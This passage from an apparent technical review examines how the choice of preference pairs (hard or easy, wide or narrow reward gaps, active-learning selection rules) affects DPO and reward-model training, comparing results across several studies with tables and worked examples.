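| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth every time. For reward models, the advantage was 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points, but training on all the pairs gave the best overall accuracy on every dataset except SHP. Qi and colleagues write that their selection surpassed the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their published reward-model results show it ahead on 11 of 20 scores (55%).

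For DPO, the selected hard pairs beat the full dataset on seven of eight scores, counting win rates with and without the length correction. But a random tenth of the data also beat the full dataset on four of the eight, so some of the apparent benefit of choosing hard pairs comes from training on fewer pairs. The selected pairs beat the random tenth by about one point on the length-corrected win rate. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 18%, the sampling error is about 1.4 points. The selected pairs were ahead on all four datasets, though, so this small advantage is probably real.

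Training on the hardest tenth of pairs hurt reasoning in particular. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, it did worse than training on the full dataset in all four comparisons and worse than training on a random tenth in three. The largest gap from the full dataset was on Skywork, where accuracy was 61.4% with the hardest tenth and 83.5% with every pair.

Two checks make it less likely that the overall result depends on the models used to compute the gaps or on response length. Computing the gaps with two other families of models changed the accuracy on Skywork by about one point. The selected responses were longer than average, but picking the longest pairs gave only 73.0%, against 75.9% for the lowest gaps. On Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth and running DPO took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs.

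The size of the selection mattered more. On SHP, reward-model accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, and it levelled off or dropped slightly with larger selections. The result at 5% may be poor because there were too few pairs or because the very hardest pairs are bad training data. Training on a random 5% would have helped to show which.

More importantly, Qi and colleagues also did not train on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps. They did test a version of Gao and colleagues' method cut down to 10% of the data, and it scored below their own selection on every measure except reasoning accuracy on Skywork. But that version is a poor substitute for the missing test. Gao and colleagues recommended keeping about half the data, and their method selects pairs by held-out loss, whereas Qi and colleagues describe it as using policy margin and reward-model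 uncertainty.

It is also unclear whether the selected pairs are close, because the selection starts with those that the Llama model ranks most wrongly. If that model misranks more than a tenth of a dataset, every selected pair has a negative gap, and some of those gaps may be large. The experiments show that pairs with the lowest gaps can be more useful than a random sample, but not that near-ties are more useful than clear-cut pairs.

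### The same method under another judge

Benchmarks that rely on a judge model can produce very different results for the same method. Gao and colleagues used their findings to design Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. Pang and colleagues later repeated the training using the published held-out losses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Starting model | Tested by | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: Selective DPO | Length-corrected: DPO | Length-corrected: Selective DPO |
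|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | Gao and colleagues | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Pang and colleagues | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Gao and colleagues | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Pang and colleagues | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

In the second set of tests, Selective DPO had the higher uncorrected win rate, but its advantage disappeared after correcting for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Length may therefore account for much of the improvement, although their own length-corrected scores also rose substantially.

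Both teams took their ordinary DPO baseline from the same earlier project. Gao and colleagues copied its reported scores, and Pang and colleagues tested its released models. The Mistral model's win rate still fell from 12.5% to 4.7% between the two papers. The most likely reason is the change of judge, though the settings for generating answers may also have differed. With this much variation, a difference of a few points between separate papers means little.

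Selective DPO did worse in two other tests by Pang and colleagues. On Argilla-7k, the Llama model won 5.2% of comparisons, against 12.2% with ordinary DPO. When training started from a version of Llama 3 that had already learned to follow instructions, the model won 1.1%, against 20.3%. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than evidence about hard pairs, but it does show that the method does not automatically work in other setups.

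Both teams also used the AlpacaEval 2 prompts to help choose their cut-offs. Gao and colleagues settled on half of UltraFeedback after seeing win rates on those prompts, and Pang and colleagues preferred the threshold that scored highest on them. This gives each method some advantage over competitors on that benchmark, and may partly explain why MixDPO did so well there but lost to ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard with the Llama model.

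### Truthfulness, safety and values

Pang and colleagues argue for keeping difficult pairs, citing an earlier finding that filtering them out hurt performance on truthfulness tasks. The paper they cite, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), did find a drawback to filtering, but the relevant experiment measured safety and helpfulness, and it did not select pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses.

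The experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe. In each pair, the chosen response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. DPO on all of these pairs produced a model with a safety rate of 71.8% and a helpfulness score of −1.62. Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses raised safety to 80.8% and helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses, which were the only pairs labeled by helpfulness, raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86.

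Gao and colleagues tested truthfulness directly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. Compared with ordinary DPO, Selective DPO lowered three models' scores by 1 to 2.3 points and raised the fourth's by 2.9. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised Mistral's score from 52.0% to 57.2%, above its DPO score of 53.1%. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison, Mistral's score fell by 7.2 points and Llama's rose by half a point. Filtering can hurt truthfulness, but the size and direction of the effect vary with the model and the share of data kept.

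These results are weak evidence about a model's values. AlpacaEval 2 mostly tests whether a judge model rates answers to ordinary requests highly. Models also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the three-band experiment partly shows that training on one model's strong preferences produces answers that another model rates highly. A language model could improve on such a benchmark by writing longer or clearer answers, without changing its position on any moral or political question. Separate tests are needed to find out whether comparisons also change those positions.

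Among the main results, those on RewardBench's safety questions come closest to testing what a model does when people disagree. On every dataset, reward models trained on Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth of pairs scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on these questions than models trained on all pairs. But the benchmark treats one answer to each question as correct, so the scores don't measure which side a model takes when people disagree. They also measure how a reward model ranks existing responses, and a language model trained with that reward model might behave differently.

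The SafeRLHF experiment did measure what a language model wrote, and the choice of pairs changed the safety rate by 24 points. The experiment sorted pairs by whether their two responses differed in safety, not by the size of the reward gap.

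## Why do the studies of easy and hard pairs contradict one another?

Different definitions of difficulty explain less of the disagreement than they seem to. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss, which is −log σ(h), where h is the implicit gap. Qi and colleagues rank them by h itself, including its sign. The loss always rises as h falls, so if both scores came from the same model, the pairs with the highest loss would be exactly those with the lowest gaps. The tenth that Qi and colleagues keep would then lie entirely within the half of UltraFeedback that Gao and colleagues discard.

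The two papers therefore recommend opposite treatment for much the same pairs. Their experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Six DPO models, each trained on half of the dataset | One ready-made Llama 3 model with earlier preference training |
| Pairs kept | Lowest-loss 50–60% | Lowest-gap 10% |
| Main comparison | All pairs | All pairs and a random 10% |
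| Datasets | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow |
| Models trained with DPO | Four SFT models, all trained on UltraChat | Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model |

### What could reverse the result

A low gap means something different for each kind of scoring model. A model trained on half of UltraFeedback misranks a pair from the other half when the pair conflicts with what the model learned from the first. A ready-made model may misrank the same pair because it learned from other labels, even if the pair is typical of UltraFeedback. This difference probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, since Qi and colleagues got similar results with three scoring models.

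The size of the selection matters more. Gao and colleagues claim that training on the easiest half of the pairs beats training on the full dataset, and Qi and colleagues show that training on the hardest tenth beats training on a random tenth. These results can both be true, because Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs hurts, since only the simplest ones remain. When Qi and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' method to select just a tenth of the data, it tied with a random tenth on one dataset and lost on three, measured by the length-corrected win rates of models trained with DPO.

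The results also conflict less on UltraFeedback, the only dataset that both teams used. There, the hardest tenth only matched the full dataset, with a length-corrected win rate of 18.4%. The clearest DPO gains came from Skywork and RLHFlow, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The advantage over random selection does seem to hold across datasets, at least for reward models. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset of human preferences, RewardBench accuracy was 70.5% with the hardest tenth, 68.0% with a random tenth and 71.1% with every pair.

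The studies also differ in how strongly DPO weights hard pairs. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01 and counted a pair as learned once its implicit gap stayed above 0.4. At that gap the pair's weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40, and a pair misranked by the same amount has a weight of 0.60. Because these weights are so similar, Qi and colleagues' argument that small gaps produce larger updates barely applies.

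The scores are hard to compare across papers. Qi and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 2.6% for Tulu 3 before any preference training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, report 12.7% for the same model on the same benchmark. That difference is several times larger than any advantage Qi and colleagues found for hard pairs over random ones.

### Clear to the judge, unclear to the model

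A pair can have a large explicit gap and a small implicit one. Huang and colleagues argue that such pairs are the most useful. In DPO's ideal solution, the implicit gap of every pair equals its true reward gap. If a reward model's score stands in for the truth, the distance left to cover is

explicit gap − implicit gap

This subtraction gives a misleading result for the *Zulu Dawn* pair. The reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. The implicit gap is therefore −5.5, and the result is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. A selection rule based on this subtraction would prioritise this mislabelled pair.

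Huang and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each gap before subtracting, and they call the result alignment potential. For this pair it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. They also selected the top tenth of a dataset with each formula and had GPT-4 judge the pairs again. GPT-4 agreed with the existing labels considerably more often on the pairs chosen using alignment potential.

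The absolute values make the rule cautious, but they don't show whether the reward model or the language model is right. If the reward model were right and the language model confidently wrong, the score would still be 0.7, even though the language model would have a lot to learn from the pair. A pair that the language model already ranked correctly by a margin of 5.5 would also score 0.7.

To test the rule, Huang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. They mainly used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. Selecting pairs by large explicit gaps or by small implicit gaps improved on the starting models, but selecting by alignment potential did best. It beat a random 40% of pairs by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

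Selecting pairs by alignment potential also helped when the models generated the new pairs themselves, though the benefit depended heavily on the training method. Starting from 10,000 pairs, the researchers added 10,000 more and trained Llama 3 again. With SimPO, the length-corrected win rate was 43.8% when the additions were selected by alignment potential and 35.8% with ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the corresponding rates were 42.8% and 42.7%.

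"Implicit gap" has yet another meaning in these experiments. DPO's implicit gap is zero for every pair before training, so Huang and colleagues calculated theirs from β times the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. This measures how likely each response's tokens are under the starting model, whereas the other two teams measured how preference training had changed a model's probabilities. The value of β also affects which pairs are chosen, since the rule ranks pairs by explicit gap alone when β is near zero and picks the smallest implicit gaps when β is very large.

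### Better answers or wider gaps?

When the gap between two responses is wide, the chosen response may also be of higher quality, which could help the model whatever the gap. Pan and colleagues separated these two effects. For each prompt, they took five responses and used a reward model to label them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tulu 3 with DPO on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two sources of prompts.

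| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Training on pairs of best and high responses also worked better than training on pairs of high and worst responses, despite the smaller gap in quality.

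A second experiment controlled the size of the gap. With the gap held nearly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points at a large gap and 7.1 at a small one. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from wider gaps at "constant" quality, but the chosen responses in those wide-gap sets scored 0.6 to 1.4 reward points higher, so only the comparisons with identical chosen responses isolate the effect of the gap.

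Their theory suggests why the rejected response matters less. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × (frequency of y among chosen responses / frequency of y among rejected responses)^(1/β)

If the chosen responses are all polite, the ratio for polite answers is similar whether the rejected responses are rude or incoherent, because neither kind contains much polite text. The rejected responses matter more when they resemble the chosen ones.

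This casts doubt on the experiment in which Pang and colleagues found that win rates fell as the rating gap narrowed. On a bounded rating scale, the chosen response can't be poor if the gap is wide, but both responses can be poor if it is narrow. Some of the apparent benefit of wide gaps may therefore have come from better chosen responses.

The quality of the chosen responses may also explain why studies disagree about how well imitation works. Pang and colleagues' Llama model won only 1.7% of comparisons after SFT on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. When Pan and colleagues applied SFT to their best responses to UltraFeedback prompts, the length-corrected win rate reached 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from DPO with rejected responses that the model generated during training. Pan and colleagues had picked their best responses from a larger pool that included answers from other models,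 so their model probably had better text to imitate. The two studies also used different starting models and judges.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this stops helping as the number of responses grows. With up to 200 responses per prompt, the trained model's performance fluctuated or fell, even though the best responses kept getting better.

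The researchers then varied both sides of the pair. They treated each prompt's 200 rewards as roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards closest to μ − 2s, μ − s, μ, μ + s and μ + 2s. This gave 21 pairings. For each pairing, they trained one model from each of four starting points, 84 models in all.

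Training worked best when the chosen response was at the maximum or μ + 2s and the rejected one was at μ − 2s, which is roughly the fifth-worst of 200. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3, pairing μ + 2s with μ − 2s gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. The maximum–minimum pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting. An exceptionally bad response may be so easy to recognise that the model learns little from it about ordinary mistakes.

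The best rejected response may not be exactly two standard deviations below the mean. When generating many responses takes too much compute, Xiao and colleagues recommend approximating that point by rejecting the worst of five random responses. In a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Their approximation still worked well, so the useful range is probably broad. Pan and colleagues' finding that the worst response made a good rejected one is consistent with this, because the worst of a small pool is rarely an extreme outlier.

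Xiao and colleagues' results conflict with the idea that only the chosen response matters. With the chosen response fixed at μ + 2s, moving the rejected one up from μ − 2s to μ + s cut Llama's win rate from 48.2% to 34.6%. That is a loss of 13.6 points, compared with at most 2.9 in Pan and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Xiao and colleagues took both responses from the same model, so two with similar rewards may differ very little. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from several sources, which could differ clearly even when their rewards were close. The gap may need to be wide enough for the model to tell the two responses apart, and widening it further may add little.

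### When both responses become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where DPO lowers the probability of both responses. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the chosen one to −55 and the rejected one to −65. The difference has grown by 10, so the loss has fallen, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response.

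The DPO step shows how this happens. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on the pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

Chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

Rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much a change that raises one response also raises the other. If the gradients are unrelated, the dot product is zero, and the chosen response rises while the rejected one falls. Suppose instead that g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and they point in similar directions, with a dot product of 1.8. The chosen response changes by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.4.

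Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses become more likely. This is harmless if those responses mean the same as the chosen one. But when *Unintentional Unalignment* trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, displacement could shift probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

Similar text is the most commonly suspected cause, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) proposes a remedy based on it. The method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so making that response less likely improves the training objective less. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another possible cause, interference between pairs. In its experiments with 64 prompts, training on one pair also changed the likelihood of responses with similar meanings. When many pairs were trained together, their updates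 interfered, and a rejected response in one pair could lower the likelihood of a chosen response in another. A filter that examines pairs one at a time could miss this, which may be one reason the filter Pang and colleagues tested did not help.

Displacement could explain why close pairs do badly under DPO yet can still be useful as examples to imitate. But responses with similar rewards need not have similar text, since a long, thorough answer and a short, clear one can be equally good. Displacement also doesn't readily explain Xiao and colleagues' narrowest comparison, between the maximum and μ + 2s, where the training loss barely fell. Displacement would let the loss fall while the answers got worse, so here the model seems to have failed to separate the two responses.

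### A pair's value depends on the model

Reward gaps and text similarity describe a pair, but they don't directly measure whether training on it helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, used influence functions to estimate this. An influence function approximates how performance on a validation set would change if one training example were removed. Their simplified version is a dot product:

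Influence of a pair = (average gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the loss on the pair)

A positive value means that a small training step on the pair would also lower the validation loss.

The researchers drew 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models with DPO, divided the training pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. They used another 300 pairs for testing.

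Training on the low-influence third raised the test loss and pushed the average implicit gap below zero. The middle third worked best, with the loss falling steadily and the gap widening. With the high-influence third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even as the average gap kept growing. This can happen because DPO's loss flattens out at large gaps. If one pair's gap rises from 3 to 7 and another's falls from 0 to −1, the average gap grows by 1.5, but the loss falls by only 0.05 on the first pair and rises by 0.62 on the second.

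Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with larger implicit gaps tended to have higher influence, with a correlation of 0.67 for a Llama model. This supports Gao and colleagues' case against the lowest-gap pairs, but it is also a reason to leave out some of the easiest ones. Their practical method keeps pairs in the middle range of both the implicit gap and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. Computing these two scores for a 1-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the influence values.

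They tested the method on larger models, with a language model as the judge. The table shows how often each trained model beat its own SFT version on AlpacaEval, after correcting for response length.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
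| Selected by alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Middle-range 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs the middle-range method dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat training on the full dataset with both models, which gives the measure some independent support. The results also show that a selection can suit one model better than another. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen. On Vicuna-Bench, it raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%, but the benchmark has only 80 questions, so part of that contrast could be chance.

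Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can benefit one model and harm another. Consistent with this, the pairs they selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than across families. But the differences between models may often be modest. Gao and colleagues found only a small loss when a 7-billion-parameter model used a smaller model's ordering of pairs by difficulty, and Qi and colleagues' three scoring models were nearly interchangeable. Models may largely agree on which pairs are hard but differ in how many of those pairs they can benefit from.

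### What remains unexplained

Each explanation covers part of the conflict:

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection size and comparison set | An easy half can beat all pairs while a hard tenth beats a random tenth | Why the hardest tenth is better than a random one |
| Wrong labels | Alignment potential avoids pairs like *Zulu Dawn* | Why correcting suspicious labels helped Gao and colleagues so little |
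| Quality of the chosen response | Much of the apparent benefit of wide gaps | The 13.6-point loss that Xiao and colleagues found with the chosen response fixed |
| Likelihood displacement | Close pairs can fail in DPO but work as examples to imitate | Why Pang and colleagues' four remedies all failed |
| Differences between models | The same filter can help Llama and not Qwen | Why Qi and colleagues could swap scoring models at little cost |

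The most puzzling result is that training on the hardest tenth of pairs worked better than training on a random tenth, because Zhang and colleagues found that low-influence pairs, which tend to have low implicit gaps, do harm. Zhang and colleagues calculated the gaps with the model they then trained, whereas Qi and colleagues used an outside model, so the two groups of pairs may overlap less than their scores suggest. A direct test would train copies of one model on equal-sized sets of its hardest, middling and easiest pairs, with chosen responses of similar quality.

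## Does asking about uncertain pairs beat asking at random?

The experiments so far chose among pairs that already had labels. A developer who pays annotators has to decide which pairs to send them before any label exists. Active learning makes this choice in a loop. A model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a selection rule scores the possible pairs, annotators label the highest-scoring ones, and the model trains on the new labels. The loop repeats with the updated model until the budget runs out. A fair baseline picks pairs at random and keeps everything else the same, including the number of labels.

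Qi and colleagues could put wrongly ranked pairs first because they already had labels showing which response had won. Before labelling, a developer can see that a model separates two responses by an implicit gap of, say, 3, but not whether it ranks them in the right order.

Asking about the most uncertain pairs works well in simulations and for simple reward models. Results are mixed in training language models, where the largest gains came from selecting pairs with a large predicted gap between the two responses.

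### How the rules choose

Suppose a reward model predicts rewards of 2.0 for response A, 1.8 for B, 0.5 for C and −2.0 for D. The margin of error is 0.2 for A, B and D but 1.5 for C. The common rules would send annotators different pairs:

| Rule | What it selects | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | The predicted gap closest to zero | A and B |
| Optimal design, simplest form | The gap with the widest margin of error | Any pair with C |
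| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | The gap whose sign is furthest from settled | B and C |
| InfoMax | The widest range of possible win probabilities | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | Most often A and B |
| Large predicted gap | A likely best response and a likely worst one | A and D |

Optimal design is a statistical method for choosing the measurements that make estimates as precise as possible. G-optimal design reduces the largest margin of error, and D-optimal design reduces the volume of parameter values that remain plausible. Neither depends on whether a gap is near zero.

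Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the predicted gap from its margin of error. The gap between B and C is 1.3, give or take 1.7, so the interval extends 0.4 below zero. The interval for A and B extends only 0.2 below zero, although their predicted gap is smaller.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and acts as if it were correct. The double version makes two draws and picks the response with the highest reward in each. It sometimes picks response C because C's reward is so uncertain, which lets the model learn more about C.

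### Simulations and simple reward models

Uncertainty sampling does best when the model's assumptions hold. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave 100 items hidden scores and simulated people's votes on pairs of them. Their best method ran a tournament in rounds, pairing items to make p(1 − p) as large as possible, where p is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the scores better than this method did.

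The simulation did not involve a language model. It compared each item with many others, so comparing an item with a close match helped to rank it among all the rest. A language model's response to a particular prompt usually appears in only a few comparisons. The simulated voters also shared one set of scores, so no pair could be contested.

Zhao and Jun show why choosing pairs only by their margin of error can waste labels. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. A rule that targets the widest margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to settle the order of every pair. Their greedy rule stops asking about a pair once its order is settled, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

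Another test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. A frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model computed each response's features, and only the weights on those features were trained on the labels. Each round added 50 labels, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The pairs chosen by the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than those chosen by five alternatives, including random selection. Among the alternatives, D-optimal design levelled off after a good start, and uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow one.

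The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favoured the greedy rule's picks over those of each of the five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. This is a useful check, but picking among finished responses is easier than training a language model to write better ones. Zhao and Jun do not establish how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

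Uncertainty sampling also failed badly in one of their simulations. It kept selecting 40 close pairs whose responses all differed in much the same way, which gave little information about the other 60. A practical rule therefore needs some way to vary the pairs it selects.

### Choosing every pair in advance

Retraining after every small batch is awkward when a company sends annotators all their work at once. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose the whole set of pairs before seeing any labels. They show that, with enough labels, the amount by which a DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one is at most

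(constant / n) × trace( I Σ⁻¹ )

Here n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ measures how much the selected comparisons reveal about each possible change to the model's parameters, and I measures how much each change affects what the model writes. The trace is the sum of the combined matrix's diagonal entries. Han and colleagues also prove that, on average over plausible true parameters, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

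Suppose only two changes matter, the first affects the output four times as much as the second, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a share w of the labels goes to the first, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1 − w). An even split gives 10, while giving two thirds of the labels to the first gives the minimum, 9. The uneven split therefore saves about a tenth of the labels.

The formula favours responses that differ in ways that affect the model's behaviour and that the other comparisons have not covered. It contains no reward gap, so it does not directly favour near-ties or clear-cut pairs. The true matrices depend on the parameters that training is supposed to find, so Han and colleagues approximate them using the starting model. This is reasonable as long as training does not change the model much.

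In one experiment, GPT-2-large, an old 774-million-parameter model, learned to write positive film reviews from 175 labels. Selected pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and staying close to the starting model than arbitrary pairs did. In another, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on 80,400 or 96,480 selected pairs from Helpful-Harmless, which were 50% and 60% of the available pairs. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's own chosen responses more often after this training than after training on the same number of arbitrary pairs. These results are encouraging, but the Pythia experiment used at least half the available pairs, so it doesn't show that a small fraction would be enough.

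### Pairs the model ranks confidently

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early active-learning method for DPO that does the opposite of uncertainty sampling. It selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps, regardless of which response the model favors. DPO gives almost no weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the method relies on the model often being confidently wrong.

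The experiment used two models of about 800 million parameters, one trained to continue film reviews positively and the other to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, and each figure below averages nine runs. Win rates compare the trained model's output with the starting model's for reviews and with human-written summaries for Reddit posts. The last column shows results from first picking the prompts for which the model's responses are hardest to predict (high entropy), then applying the gap rule.

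| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gap | High entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the combined rule did about as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768. It gave no advantage in the first batch of 128, as expected, because the model had not yet learned anything about the annotator's preferences. Muldrew and colleagues later found that the rule had selected many pairs that the model ranked confidently but wrongly, far more than random selection had.

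The rule helps less as the model improves. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that it did well on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but did worse than random selection on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They suggest that once a model's implicit gaps become fairly accurate, the largest gaps mostly belong to pairs it already ranks correctly.

Lin and colleagues' own rule is a form of optimal design. For each pair, it calculates how the implicit gap would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, then selects the pairs whose pattern of change differs most from those of the pairs already labelled. A full calculation would need a number for every parameter, so they compress each response's gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to the same length, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

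In each round, the language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of them. ActiveDPO produced higher average rewards than random selection and two other rules on two datasets and three models, although the final rewards were sometimes close. A reward model trained on human preferences both supplied the labels and graded the results, so it's unclear how much of the gain people would notice. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data.

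### Selecting for a wide gap

The broadest comparison of selection rules supports choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open-weight models answer each UltraFeedback prompt. A set of small reward networks predicted the quality of each response, with their disagreement used as the margin of error. The rule being tested then chose two responses, a judge model rated both, and the networks trained on the result before the next batch.

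They introduced two rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that scores highest in a random draw of plausible rewards with the one that scores lowest in such a draw. DeltaUCB selects the pair whose rewards could differ most within their margins of error. In the earlier example, both rules would usually choose A and D.

Melikidze and colleagues used the dataset from each rule to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives percentage-point gains over the starting model. The language-model column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column uses RewardBench 2.

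| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Judge all 30, pair best with worst | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always prefer a large Qwen model to a small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

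InfoMax, the rule that selected most directly for uncertainty, produced a worse language model than random selection did. Its reward models scored slightly higher than those from random selection, but by less than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling paired good responses with each other, which left little difference to learn from.

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by either new rule produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that active selection can match or beat static methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

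Uncertainty may explain little of this gain. The last rule in the table uses no labels and always treats the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Under DPO, training on its pairs produced the best language model. The pairs were much less useful for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO, probably because they came from only two models. But the rule's success suggests that much of the benefit under DPO comes from pairing a good response with a bad one. Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most also supports this. The comparison doesn't include a rule that uses predicted quality but ignores the margins of error, which would show how much the uncertainty estimates add.

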